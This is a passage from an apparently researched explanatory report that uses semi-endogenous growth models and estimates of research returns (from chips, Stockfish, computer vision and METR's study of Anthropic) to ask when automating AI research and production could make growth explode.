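Production may be even less favorable to an explosion than the formula above implies. In that formula, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1, so adding machines always raises output somewhat. Most evidence puts the elasticity at 1 or below. If it is below 1, workers become the bottleneck as machines accumulate, and output is roughly proportional to A · L. Capital then grows only as fast as technology, and the condition becomes β < λ, the same as for the software loop.

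Aghion and colleagues examine this stricter case, with λ = 1. Their proof that an explosion follows when β is below 1 is short enough to give here. With convenient units and no wear, the two growth rates are

growth of A = K · A^(−β)

growth of K = A / K

If technology and capital grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant, and so would the growth rate of capital. But the growth rate of technology, (K/A) · A^(1−β), would keep rising, so the two rates cannot stay equal, and technology eventually grows faster than capital. The product of the two growth rates is A^(1−β). Since technology has the higher rate, its rate exceeds the square root of this product, A^((1−β)/2). Because this is a positive power of A, the growth rate of technology rises with A fast enough to become infinite at a finite date.

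In this paper, automating research leads to a singularity only if β is below 1, a condition readers sometimes overlook. The estimate for the whole economy is about 3, and Aghion and colleagues say that a higher β would prevent the explosion even if AI did all research.

### Faster growth without an explosion

Automating research would still raise long-run growth. Without automation, long-run technological growth is population growth times λ/β. With it, in the stricter case, Trammell and Korinek find that the multiplier becomes λ/(β − λ). If r is one third, the multiplier rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so a population that grows by 1 percent a year would sustain technological growth of 0.5 percent instead of 0.33.

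Before the economy settles down to that rate, it could go through a period of much faster growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the chips made by Nvidia, the leading supplier, could have supported about 10 million AI researchers in early 2026 if the software had been as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers. The estimate assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is very uncertain. At 10^16, which Erdil and Besiroglu take from the high end of the range in the same source, the number would be 1 million.

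The growth of this capacity matters more than its size. The computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If research input grew at that pace for long enough, an r of one third would give technological growth of roughly 30 percent a year, over twenty times the pace human research has sustained. Rising investment could support this for a while, because computers and similar equipment still account for less than 2 percent of American output. Eventually their share would have to stop rising, and the scarcity of people in production would slow growth again.

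The boom might not end that way, because it would bring forward whatever inventions allow machines to take over production too. Trammell and Korinek therefore think an acceleration that would be temporary if AI did only research may be permanent in practice.

### When AI also takes over production

Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines do all the work of production while technology improves at a given rate g. Capital no longer needs workers to go with it, so output is Y = A · K. If people invest a share s of output, and machines never wear out,

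growth of Y = g + s · A

Trammell and Korinek interpret A in this equation as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5, people invest 20 percent of output and technology improves by 2 percent a year. Output then grows by 12 percent a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 22 percent, and after 70 years it is 42 percent. Growth accelerates forever even though AI contributes nothing to research in this example, but it does not reach infinity at any date.

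If AI also does the research, growth becomes explosive under weak conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with an argument from increasing returns. Output is Y = A · K^α, where A is ideas and K is capital, which now includes the AI workers. Under these conditions, doubling investment in both capital and research eventually more than doubles output.

- Twice as much capital multiplies output by 2^α.
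- Twice as much research input eventually multiplies technology, and therefore output, by 2^r.
- Together they multiply output by 2^(α + r). If α + r is above 1, output more than doubles, which pays for more than a doubling of investment in the next round.

Economists often assume that α would be 1 in such an economy, because anyone could double output by building an exact copy of every factory and its AI workforce. With r = 0.32, doubling investment would then raise output 2.5-fold. The argument still works without perfect copying, as long as α is above 0.68.

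The same inequality failed in the spending loop, where α was only 0.4 because people did the other 60 percent of the work, and 0.4 + 0.32 is well below 1. Automating production does not raise the returns to research, but it shrinks the share of production that money cannot expand. Natural resources would still be in that share, but Trammell and Korinek estimate that they account for less than 5 percent of current output, far below r. So although a low r is a strong argument against an explosion from research alone, it is a weak argument against one once AI can do everything.

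Erdil and Besiroglu usually use "explosive growth" in a less extreme sense, to mean a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30 percent. They consider the increasing-returns argument fairly strong, partly because semi-endogenous models can explain both why growth accelerated in ancient times and why it was steady in the twentieth century. But this evidence shares the weaknesses of the ancient data, and they give some weight to rival accounts in which institutions, such as property rights, matter more than the number of researchers.

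### When both loops run together

The software loop and the spending loop can together push growth over the threshold even if neither would alone. Suppose r is 0.8 in software, so software research would slow down if the number of chips were fixed. Better software also makes AI more useful, and its developers spend some of the additional revenue on chips. If each 1 percent improvement in software leads them to expand their stock of chips by e percent, research input rises by 1 + e percent, and the condition for an explosion becomes r · (1 + e) > 1. With r = 0.8, e has to be above 0.25, which means that each doubling of software efficiency would have to increase the stock of chips by at least about 19 percent.

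*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition of this kind for an economy with many research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, chip design and software research each benefit from progress in the other. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Testing each loop separately can therefore give the wrong answer, because it leaves out how the loops strengthen each other.

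### Are better researchers the same as more researchers?

The formula R = S · H treats a gain in software efficiency as an increase in the number of researchers. This is convenient but has the weakness Tadepalli illustrated with first-year students and Alec Radford. A laboratory whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher, run the same number at twice the speed, or run a larger and more capable model. These choices affect λ differently.

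**Copies** are closest to what the formula assumes. Doubling the number of copies multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. Copies of a single model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they would tend to have the same ideas. On the other hand, a growing human research force has to recruit less able people, while a company can, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, pick its best AI system and copy only that.

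This selection effect may be large. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Without that decline, they estimate, r would be about 3/5 instead of 1/3. If that figure applies to the spending loop, r would be about equal to a labor share of 0.6. The loop gain would then be about 1, and a constant number of people could sustain exponential growth.

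**Speed** avoids the problem of duplication. If everything in a research project happens twice as fast, the project makes two years of progress in one, whatever the value of λ. With q for speed and N for the number of researchers, the idea production function becomes

growth of A = ν · q · N^λ · A^(−β)

Researchers' speed has an exponent of 1, even when their number has a lower exponent, λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7 in software research. If developers use every efficiency gain to run more copies, the growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.2) and growth slows down. If they use the gains to run copies faster, the growth rate is proportional to S^(0.3) and growth explodes.

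But faster thinking does not make experiments run faster. If researchers spend half of a project thinking and half waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. The benefit of faster thinking therefore depends on how much the supply of computing power for experiments limits a laboratory's work.

**Ability** is the hardest to put in the formula, because no fixed number of ordinary researchers equals one excellent one. Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run a model that does as much research as three of its predecessors. Research input then triples with each doubling of S, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1.58, so r only has to be above 0.63 for an explosion. If the better model did only as much as 1.5 predecessors, r would have to be above 1.7, but the laboratory would then do better to run two copies of the old model.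 Because it can choose copies whenever they are the better use of a gain, each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research input.

Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect more than that minimum. Each additional human researcher is a separate brain that can exchange information with others only very slowly, but additional computing power can go into a single larger system whose parts communicate quickly. They compare human researchers to a population in which everyone has to live on a separate farm. A study of that population would underestimate what people can achieve when they gather in laboratories and cities. λ might therefore be higher for these larger AI systems than for people, and returns to more investment might even increase. AI research offers some precedent, since developers made great progress after a 2009 paper by Rajat Raina and colleagues showed that graphics chips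 could do much more of the computation in parallel.

Greater ability might also lower β. Ideas may get harder to find partly because new researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Aghion and colleagues note that an AI able to absorb far more existing knowledge might avoid this problem. If many discoveries come from combining existing ideas, a larger model could also search combinations that no human could keep in mind. But if the good ideas are simply running out, a more able AI would face the same shortage as people.

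Nearly all estimates of λ and β come from human research, and these arguments all concern differences between AI and human researchers. Most of the arguments suggest that the estimates understate the feedback, but none shows by how much. Duplication of ideas by identical copies could instead make the feedback weaker than the estimates imply.

### How long it takes to add a researcher

A person needs well over twenty years to become a researcher, and most of the cost recurs for every new one. A company trains an AI model once, over months, and can then copy it onto another chip in minutes.

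Slow human reproduction also ended the ancient loop in Kremer's model. Even the fast-growing American population of the 1820s took 24 years to double. The computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling almost thirty times as fast. Computing power also has no counterpart to the demographic transition, since companies with higher incomes tend to buy more chips.

Fast copying removes the delay in training researchers, but it does not add computing capacity to run them. Once every available chip is running the best model, each additional copy requires building another chip. Erdil and Besiroglu tested a related delay in a simpler growth model without technological progress, where investment took a few years to add AI workers. The delay lowered the predicted growth rate only slightly.

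Delays matter more in the software loop because each step takes less time than the last. Some improvements work as soon as a developer installs them, but others require training a new model. Suppose each training run takes three months. In the r = 1.5 example, software becomes 512 times as efficient in about two years and eight months. The next 8-fold gain would have to take less than ten weeks, which is shorter than a single training run.

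## How quickly do ideas get harder to find in software and chip design?

The software loop explodes if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and the spending loop explodes if r is above labor's share of production. Economists can't observe r directly, so they estimate it by comparing the research that went into a field with the improvement in its technology. In the long run technology grows r times as fast as research input, so the simplest estimate of r is technology's growth rate divided by research input's growth rate. From 1948 to 2014 American productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of about 0.27.

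*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with more careful methods and finds that it can be wrong by a factor of three. But even the best method needs good measures of research and progress, which are hard to get.

### Measuring research and progress

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For the American economy, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the wage of highly educated workers, measured as men with at least four years of college. This gives an "effective number of researchers" that does not rise just because pay does. Erdil and colleagues point out, however, that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015.

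Deciding which research to count is harder. Bloom and his coauthors wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but gave up because work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. In a young field, this choice can determine the estimate of r. Someone studying chess programs could count only the developers of the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count starts near zero and grows much faster, so it gives a lower r.

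Progress is also hard to measure. For a whole economy, economists use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of labor and capital. Any error in measuring those contributions ends up in the remainder. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004, and another data set in which it barely grew. For software, the usual measure is the reduction in computing power a program needs to do the same task, and this reduction varies with the task and its size.

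The unit used to measure software also matters, because the threshold of r = 1 for the software loop assumes that doubling software doubles research input. Suppose software efficiency doubles twice for every doubling of research, but each doubling of efficiency lets AI do only 1.4 times as much research. Then r is 2 when measured in efficiency but only 1 when measured in research capacity, which is what the loop depends on.

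### The whole economy and Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace later took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Yet their data give chips an r of about 5, one of the highest values for any technology and far above the 0.32 for the economy as a whole.

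Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research increased 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts.

| | American economy, 1948–2014 | Chips, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research input | nearly 30-fold | 18-fold |
| Improvement in technology | 2.5-fold | 2 million-fold |
| r | 0.32 | 5 |
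| β, if λ = 1 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Fall in research productivity with each doubling of technology | 88% | 13% |

Research productivity in the last row is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. In chips, it fell by about 13 percent each time the technology doubled, which adds up to an 18-fold decline over 21 doublings. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a similar factor while productivity only slightly more than doubled. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but we can't infer r from the 18-fold decline without knowing how far the technology advanced.

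Even with an r of 5, automating chip research might not be enough for an explosion, because a better chip design adds no AI researchers until a factory has made the chips. Transistor counts are also an imperfect measure of how much research a chip can support. The estimate is sensitive to how research is measured, too. Erdil and colleagues cite a critique by Guzey and coauthors, who argue that Bloom's results, especially for Moore's Law, do not hold under reasonable changes to that measure.

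### Why smooth growth hides λ and β

Suppose research input grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.33 percent. With λ = 1 and β = 3, adding researchers raises growth a lot, and ideas quickly get harder to find. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, both effects are half as strong. Both pairs predict the same growth every year, so such data can't distinguish them, however much we collect. A sudden change in research input would. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, growth would at first double in the first case but rise by only 41 percent in the second.

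National research effort rarely changes that abruptly. In the American data, the correlation between research input and productivity is 0.974, close to the maximum of 1. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would.

They nevertheless fitted the full idea production function, with random shocks, to these data. The best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, but the standard errors were 0.82 and 2.51, so both could easily be much lower or higher. The estimate of the ratio r = λ/β was more precise, with a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.056 among fits with a positive λ.

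That condition on λ matters. When the three economists refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that hiring more researchers slows progress. A standard test could not rule out that λ is zero and research makes no difference. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers caused the growth must believe it for other reasons. There are good ones, since inventions require people to develop them. But the data provide little evidence that this measure of research is the right one, and if it is wrong, so is the estimate of 0.32.

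Goldschlag, Teresa Fort and three others go further and deny that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed individual American firms over more than four decades and found that patents per dollar of research had held steady or risen, according to a summary by Goldschlag and Ozimek. The link between a firm's ideas and its growth was also fairly stable. The researchers concluded that growth was weak because some trend had slowed all firms alike. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest that new ideas may spread more slowly between firms, or that an aging population produces fewer start-ups.

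If so, β could be far below 3, and r far higher. But patents are a poor unit of progress. Constant patents per dollar imply a β of about 1 if each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, but about zero if each adds a fixed percentage. Changes in patent law also alter what a patent is worth. And a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to the economy's technology. The explanation also requires a drag on growth that happened to offset the rise in research. Jones dismissed this kind of coincidence as ad hoc in 1995, but there is now some firm-level evidence for the drag, though not yet an agreed cause.

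### Chess engines and other software

Software offers better data in at least one case, the free chess program Stockfish, whose developers have published frequent updates since 2013. They test proposed changes on a shared network of computers called Fishtest, which keeps a public record of every test. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as research input. For output, they converted gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power, counting about 99 points on the Elo rating scale as a doubling of efficiency.

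The amount of testing rose and fell enough for the two exponents to be estimated separately. The best fit for 2013 to 2024 was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, too close to 1 to rule out 1. If testing had no effect on progress, a fit this good would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

The shortcut gives a much higher r than the fitted model here because it treats temporarily fast growth as permanent. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the ratio of growth rates is 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.825. At the fitted value, 23 percent growth in testing would sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. According to the fitted model, Stockfish was still far behind its long-run path, so improvements came easily, but progress should have been slowing.

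The result still depends on a few choices. Much of the progress came in a jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. When Erdil and colleagues used the first four-fifths of the data to predict the last fifth, the model did slightly better than one in which testing had no effect. But they split the data so that the 2020 jump fell in the earlier part, because otherwise the comparison would mostly have measured how well each model handled the jump. Causation may also run the other way, with developers running more tests when the program is improving quickly.

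For each of four other kinds of software, the researchers had only one figure for the overall rate of progress. They measured the amount of research by the number of people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
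| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The ranges are wide because a single figure narrows them only slightly, and they don't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, but its two-year doubling time is the roughest estimate in the table. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from Moore's Law and another paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

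All five software estimates are well above the economy-wide figure of 0.32, but they are too close to 1, or too uncertain, to show whether the software loop would explode.

### From computer vision to frontier AI

None of these programs closely resembles a large language model. Developers can test a change to a chess program by playing many quick games, but they may need an expensive training run to test a change to a language model. Computer vision is a closer comparison because it also relies on training large neural networks.

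In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it for how fully automated AI research would differ. They build on earlier work by Eth and Davidson, who argued that r could be high enough for an explosion.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
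| More capable models | Efficient training also yields better models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training | Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools raise ability further | 4 |
| Constant computing power for experiments | In the past it kept growing | 3 |
| Constant scale of hardware | Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each larger scale opens up | 1.7 |
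| Approaching the limits of software | Returns fall as efficiency nears its maximum | 1.2 |

The first adjustment addresses the problem of units. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency allows a better model, and that this improvement is worth as much as two doublings of the number of copies. They chose two as a compromise between the 1.7 doublings suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

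That choice alone can determine whether r is above the threshold of 1. Using 1.7 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, gives a final r of about 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold. Using 2.5 gives 1.5, and omitting the adjustment gives 0.6. Several of the other steps are just as uncertain. Together, the upward adjustments multiply the starting value by almost three and the downward ones divide it by more than three, so the final r is close to the starting value mainly because large adjustments cancel.

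Davidson and Houlden give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60 percent that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. In their model, r then declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so an explosion with a starting r of 1.2 speeds up for a while and then slows down.

### Could growing computing power explain the gains?

The number of AI researchers and their computing power for experiments both grew. An estimate that counts only the researchers attributes to them what the additional chips contributed.

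A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. Over three years, the number of researchers doubles once and computing power for experiments doubles three times. Research input then doubles twice, and if the true r for the combined input is 1, software also doubles twice. An economist who counts only researchers would divide two doublings of software by one doubling of researchers and report an r of 2. But if computing power had stayed fixed, doubling the researchers would have produced only half a doubling of software, so the estimate is four times too high for a software loop with fixed hardware.

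Davidson and Houlden's two corrections for computing power reduce r from 4 to 1.7, a little more than half. In the example, the right reduction would be three quarters. They defend the smaller reduction by arguing that the most informative experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. Those training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories cannot run many more such experiments than before. Improvements made after training also depend less on large experiments.

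The estimate of the effect of hardware scale comes from comparing two measurements. Computer vision overall became twice as efficient every 9 months, while OpenAI found that the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Multiplying r by 9/16 treats the whole difference as an effect of growing hardware, although the two studies also used different methods.

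The chess estimate of 0.825 uses Fishtest's count of computer tests, not a count of people, so it describes what more testing achieves. It doesn't show how much a larger team could do with the same number of tests, which is closer to the situation of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

### Do estimates from people apply to AI?

Other errors make r look too low. Ekerdt and Wu correct for the falling average ability of researchers, and this raises r for the American economy from about 1/3 to 3/5. Their correction implies that effective research grew only a little over half as fast as the usual measure.

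The same could be true of computer vision, where the number of authors rose steeply after 2012 and many of them were newcomers. However, nobody has measured the decline in ability for software researchers, and applying a correction from the whole economy to them would be a mistake. Correcting for ability is also not enough to determine how much copies of one model would duplicate each other's work. λ matters for that question as well as r, and λ is the less certain of the two. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of about 0.6.

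### Inferring r from faster progress at Anthropic

If AI already does part of the research at a leading laboratory, we might be able to estimate r directly from the laboratory's recent progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

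METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR considers two explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

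But even an exact doubling would not be enough to determine r. In the idea production function, growth doubles when R^λ · A^(−β) doubles. If software has meanwhile become X times as efficient, research input must have risen by a factor of 2^(1/λ) · X^(1/r). The table is based on the assumptions that λ is 0.5 and X is 10.

| r | Increase in research input needed to double growth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13-fold |
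| 1 | 40-fold |
| 0.5 | 400-fold |

Anyone who knew how much research input had grown could calculate r. But research input includes staff, the work that AI does and computing power for experiments, and there is no agreed way to add them up. METR examined data on staff, computing power and AI use. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

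Faster growth also doesn't mean that r is above 1. In the first section's example, r was only 1/3, but doubling the research workforce still doubled growth at first. Growth then slowly returned to its old rate. AI that takes over more and more research tasks could repeat this effect several times. Each step would raise research input and speed up progress, whether or not the loop could sustain itself once AI did all the research.

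Some of the speed-up may not come from research input. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that, on several measures, models that reason step by step before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. These models arrived at about the same time as developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to produce answers. A new method of this kind can raise the growth rate without changing λ or β. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025.

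If the 80 percent is right, the finding does measure how much AI adds to research. Progress was twice as fast as before with AI and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without it, so AI multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7. That is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much research input if λ is 1, or 2.8 times as much if λ is 0.5.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes another of METR's conclusions, that it observed no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence against a near-term ceiling. It is weaker evidence about β, because growing research input can hide diminishing returns for a long time. For example, chips improved at a steady pace for four decades while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold.

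## How much of research must be automated before growth explodes?

The thresholds for r in the software and spending loops assume that AI does every research task, but for now people still do some of them. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, growth can explode while people still do part of the research, and a simple formula gives the share of tasks that AI has to take over.

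### From a share of tasks to an exponent

Economists usually model partial automation with a list of tasks. Aghion and colleagues build on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which people do each task until someone automates it and machines do it from then on. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, such as reading papers, writing code and analyzing data. At σ = 1, research input is the tenth root of the product of the work that goes into each:

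R = (x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀)^(1/10)

If AI does three of the tasks, doubling the amount of AI labor doubles three of the ten factors and multiplies R by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. In general, with M for AI labor and L for the number of human researchers,

R = constant · M^f · L^(1−f)

The automated share f is the exponent on AI labor. The table shows how much research input rises when AI labor increases while the number of people stays the same.

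| Increase in AI labor | f = 10% | f = 30% | f = 60% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 |

Automation also gives research a one-time increase in speed, because people can move to the remaining tasks. If 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten tasks, each task gets 10 of them. Once AI does three tasks, each of the other seven gets about 14. Even if AI does no more work on its three tasks than people did before, research input rises by 28 percent. This increase doesn't affect whether growth can explode, which depends only on the exponent.

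In the software loop, AI labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, S. With a constant number of human researchers, the idea production function becomes

growth of S = constant · S^(f·λ − β)

Automation thus offsets part of the diminishing returns, which fall from β to β − f·λ. Growth explodes if f·λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if f·r > 1. At r = 1.5, AI has to do more than 67 percent of software research, and at r = 1.2, more than 83 percent. If r is 1 or less, even full automation is not enough. Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from 0.4, where growth does not explode at any level of automation, to 3.6, where it explodes once AI does more than about 28 percent of the research.

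An economy just past the threshold behaves almost exactly like one just short of it. The table uses r = 1.5, λ = 1, and software that at first improves at a rate of 1 per year.

| Share of software research that AI does | Gain in software that changes the growth rate by a factor of two | Years until software is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8-fold (growth halves) | never |
| 60% | 33,000-fold (growth halves) | never |
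| 70% | 1-billion-fold (growth doubles) | 30 |
| 80% | 181-fold (growth doubles) | 7.5 |
| 100% | 8-fold (growth doubles) | 3 |

With either 60 or 70 percent of research automated, software improves at a nearly constant exponential rate for many years. Raising automation from zero to 60 percent has a far larger near-term effect than raising it from 60 to 70 percent, even though only the second increase crosses the threshold for explosive growth.

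### Automating part of research and part of production

In the spending loop, if AI does a share f of research and the number of people is constant, the idea production function becomes

growth of A = constant · K^(f·λ) · A^(−β)

Capital still grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)) in the long run, so f·λ / (1−α) must be larger than β for growth to explode, which is the condition Trammell and Korinek state for partial automation. Since r = λ/β, this is equivalent to f · r > 1−α, where 1−α is labor's share of production.

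With a labor share of 0.6 and the economy-wide r of 0.32, the condition fails even at f = 1. Without population growth, technology then grows only as a power of time. Each time the elapsed time doubles, technology improves by a factor of about 1.25 if people do all the research and about 1.6 if AI does all of it.

Automating production as well lowers the threshold, as the next table shows for an r of 0.32.

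| Share of production that still depends on people or other fixed inputs | Share of research that AI has to do |
|---|---|
| 60% | no share is enough |
| 30% | 94% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 5% | 16% |

The last row describes an economy in which machines do all the work of production and only natural resources are fixed.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate partial automation with a more favorable case, in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5. With λ = 1, the loop gain is 2, twice what an explosion requires. If β is instead 3.1, the same automation gives a loop gain of only 0.32, and an explosion would require machines to do about 76 percent of the tasks in both sectors.

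Trammell corrected the published proof for partial automation. Aghion and his coauthors had multiplied the growth rates of technology and capital, as in their proof for full automation, but the final step of the algebra did not follow. The correction did not change the condition, and Trammell and Korinek give the same threshold, with exponential growth if the two sides are exactly equal.

A bigger worry is that the σ = 1 model fits the past poorly. In Zeira's model, machines' share of income equals α, the share of tasks they do, and long-run growth in income per person equals the growth of technology divided by 1−α. If machines went from doing a third of the tasks to half, growth would rise by a third. Yet industry kept automating through most of the twentieth century while growth and machines' share of income stayed roughly stable.

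One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Another is that σ is below 1. If new tasks are the reason, counting how many of today's tasks AI can do overstates how close it is to doing everything. Trammell and Korinek make this point about forecasts based on O*NET, a catalog of what workers do in each American occupation. They add that new tasks can't protect human work forever, because people have a limited set of abilities, and machines with all of them could do the new tasks too.

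### What research budgets reveal about f

At σ = 1, the automated share also equals the share of spending that goes to machines. If f is 0.3, a cost-minimizing laboratory spends 30 percent of its budget on machines whatever their price, so it buys twice as many when the price halves. Economists can therefore estimate the exponent on machines from research budgets.

Machines play a small part in most American research, measured by their share of spending. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used a federal survey of universities to calculate the share of each field's research spending that went to equipment. The share was about 6 percent in science and engineering as a whole, 14 percent in chemistry, 15 percent in physics, and between 7 and 11 percent in the branches of engineering.

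They then asked whether research that relies on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is different. Their data cover computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's gain in accuracy over earlier models with the computing power it used and the ability of its authors. Ability was the hardest to measure, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records, and used a single number from inside that network as their measure of the team's ability.

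In the combined data for 136 models, 1 percent more computing power was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human ability was associated with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. Computing power therefore accounts for 34 to 37 percent of the sum of the two exponents, about six times the share of equipment in university science and engineering.

A higher share raises long-run growth because it strengthens the spending loop. If people remain the bottleneck in production and machines take over research tasks without changing λ, then

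growth of A = r / (1 − f·r) × growth in the number of people

At r = 1/3, the multiplier rises from 0.33 with no automation to 0.4 when half of research is automated and 0.5 when all of it is. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a much larger effect. They calculate that if deep learning spread through all of American research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it did on average over the past 70 years.

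That estimate is sensitive to β. To illustrate how growth depends on machines' share, they set β at 0.5, far below the 3.1 implied by U.S. data, and raise the exponent on machines without lowering the exponent on people. With r = 0.32 and a fixed λ, raising machines' share from 6 to 36 percent would speed up long-run growth by only about 11 percent. Their model also rules out an explosion by assumption, because it requires f·r to be below 1.

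The computing power in the data is used to train and test models. It is research equipment, like a telescope, and does not do a researcher's job. The 36 percent is therefore an estimate of how much this kind of research depends on capital in general, and the part that consists of AI labor could be much smaller.

### Four loops that share the same AI labor

The software loop and the spending loop each leave something out. Better software also helps to design chips, and better chips run more AI workers of every kind, including those in factories and offices. Davidson and colleagues put all these links into one model. AI labor in their model depends on software efficiency (S), chip quality (H) and the capital that people invest in chips, which grows with the total capital stock (K):

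M = constant · S · H · K

AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, fH in chip research, fA in general research and fY in production. To find out whether growth explodes, suppose AI labor rises by 1 percent while the number of people stays the same.

1. Research input in software rises by fS percent. Software eventually improves by fS · rS percent, where rS is the returns to software research.
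2. Chip quality improves by fH · rH percent in the same way.
3. General technology improves by fA · rA percent. This raises output, and people invest part of the gain. Once capital has caught up, the capital stock is larger by fA · rA / (1−α) percent.
4. In production, AI does some of the work that people used to do. Output rises by (1−α) · fY percent at first, and by fY percent once capital has caught up. The capital stock also grows by fY percent.

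AI labor is a product of software, chip quality and capital, so these percentages add up. If they come to more than 1 percent, the initial increase in AI labor produces an even larger one, and growth explodes. The condition is

fS · rS + fH · rH + fA · rA / (1−α) + fY > 1

The left side is the loop gain of the whole system. If AI works only in software research, the condition reduces to f · r > 1, and if it works only in general research, to f · r > 1−α. Trammell and Korinek describe the full condition as a generalization of their own.

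Davidson and colleagues calibrate returns at about 1 for software and 5 for chips, based on estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. General research has a weight of about 0.53, which is the loop gain of the spending loop under full automation, and production has a weight of 1. The threshold for any group of sectors is 1 divided by the sum of their weights.

| Where AI does the same share of tasks | Sum of weights | Share needed for an explosion |
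|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
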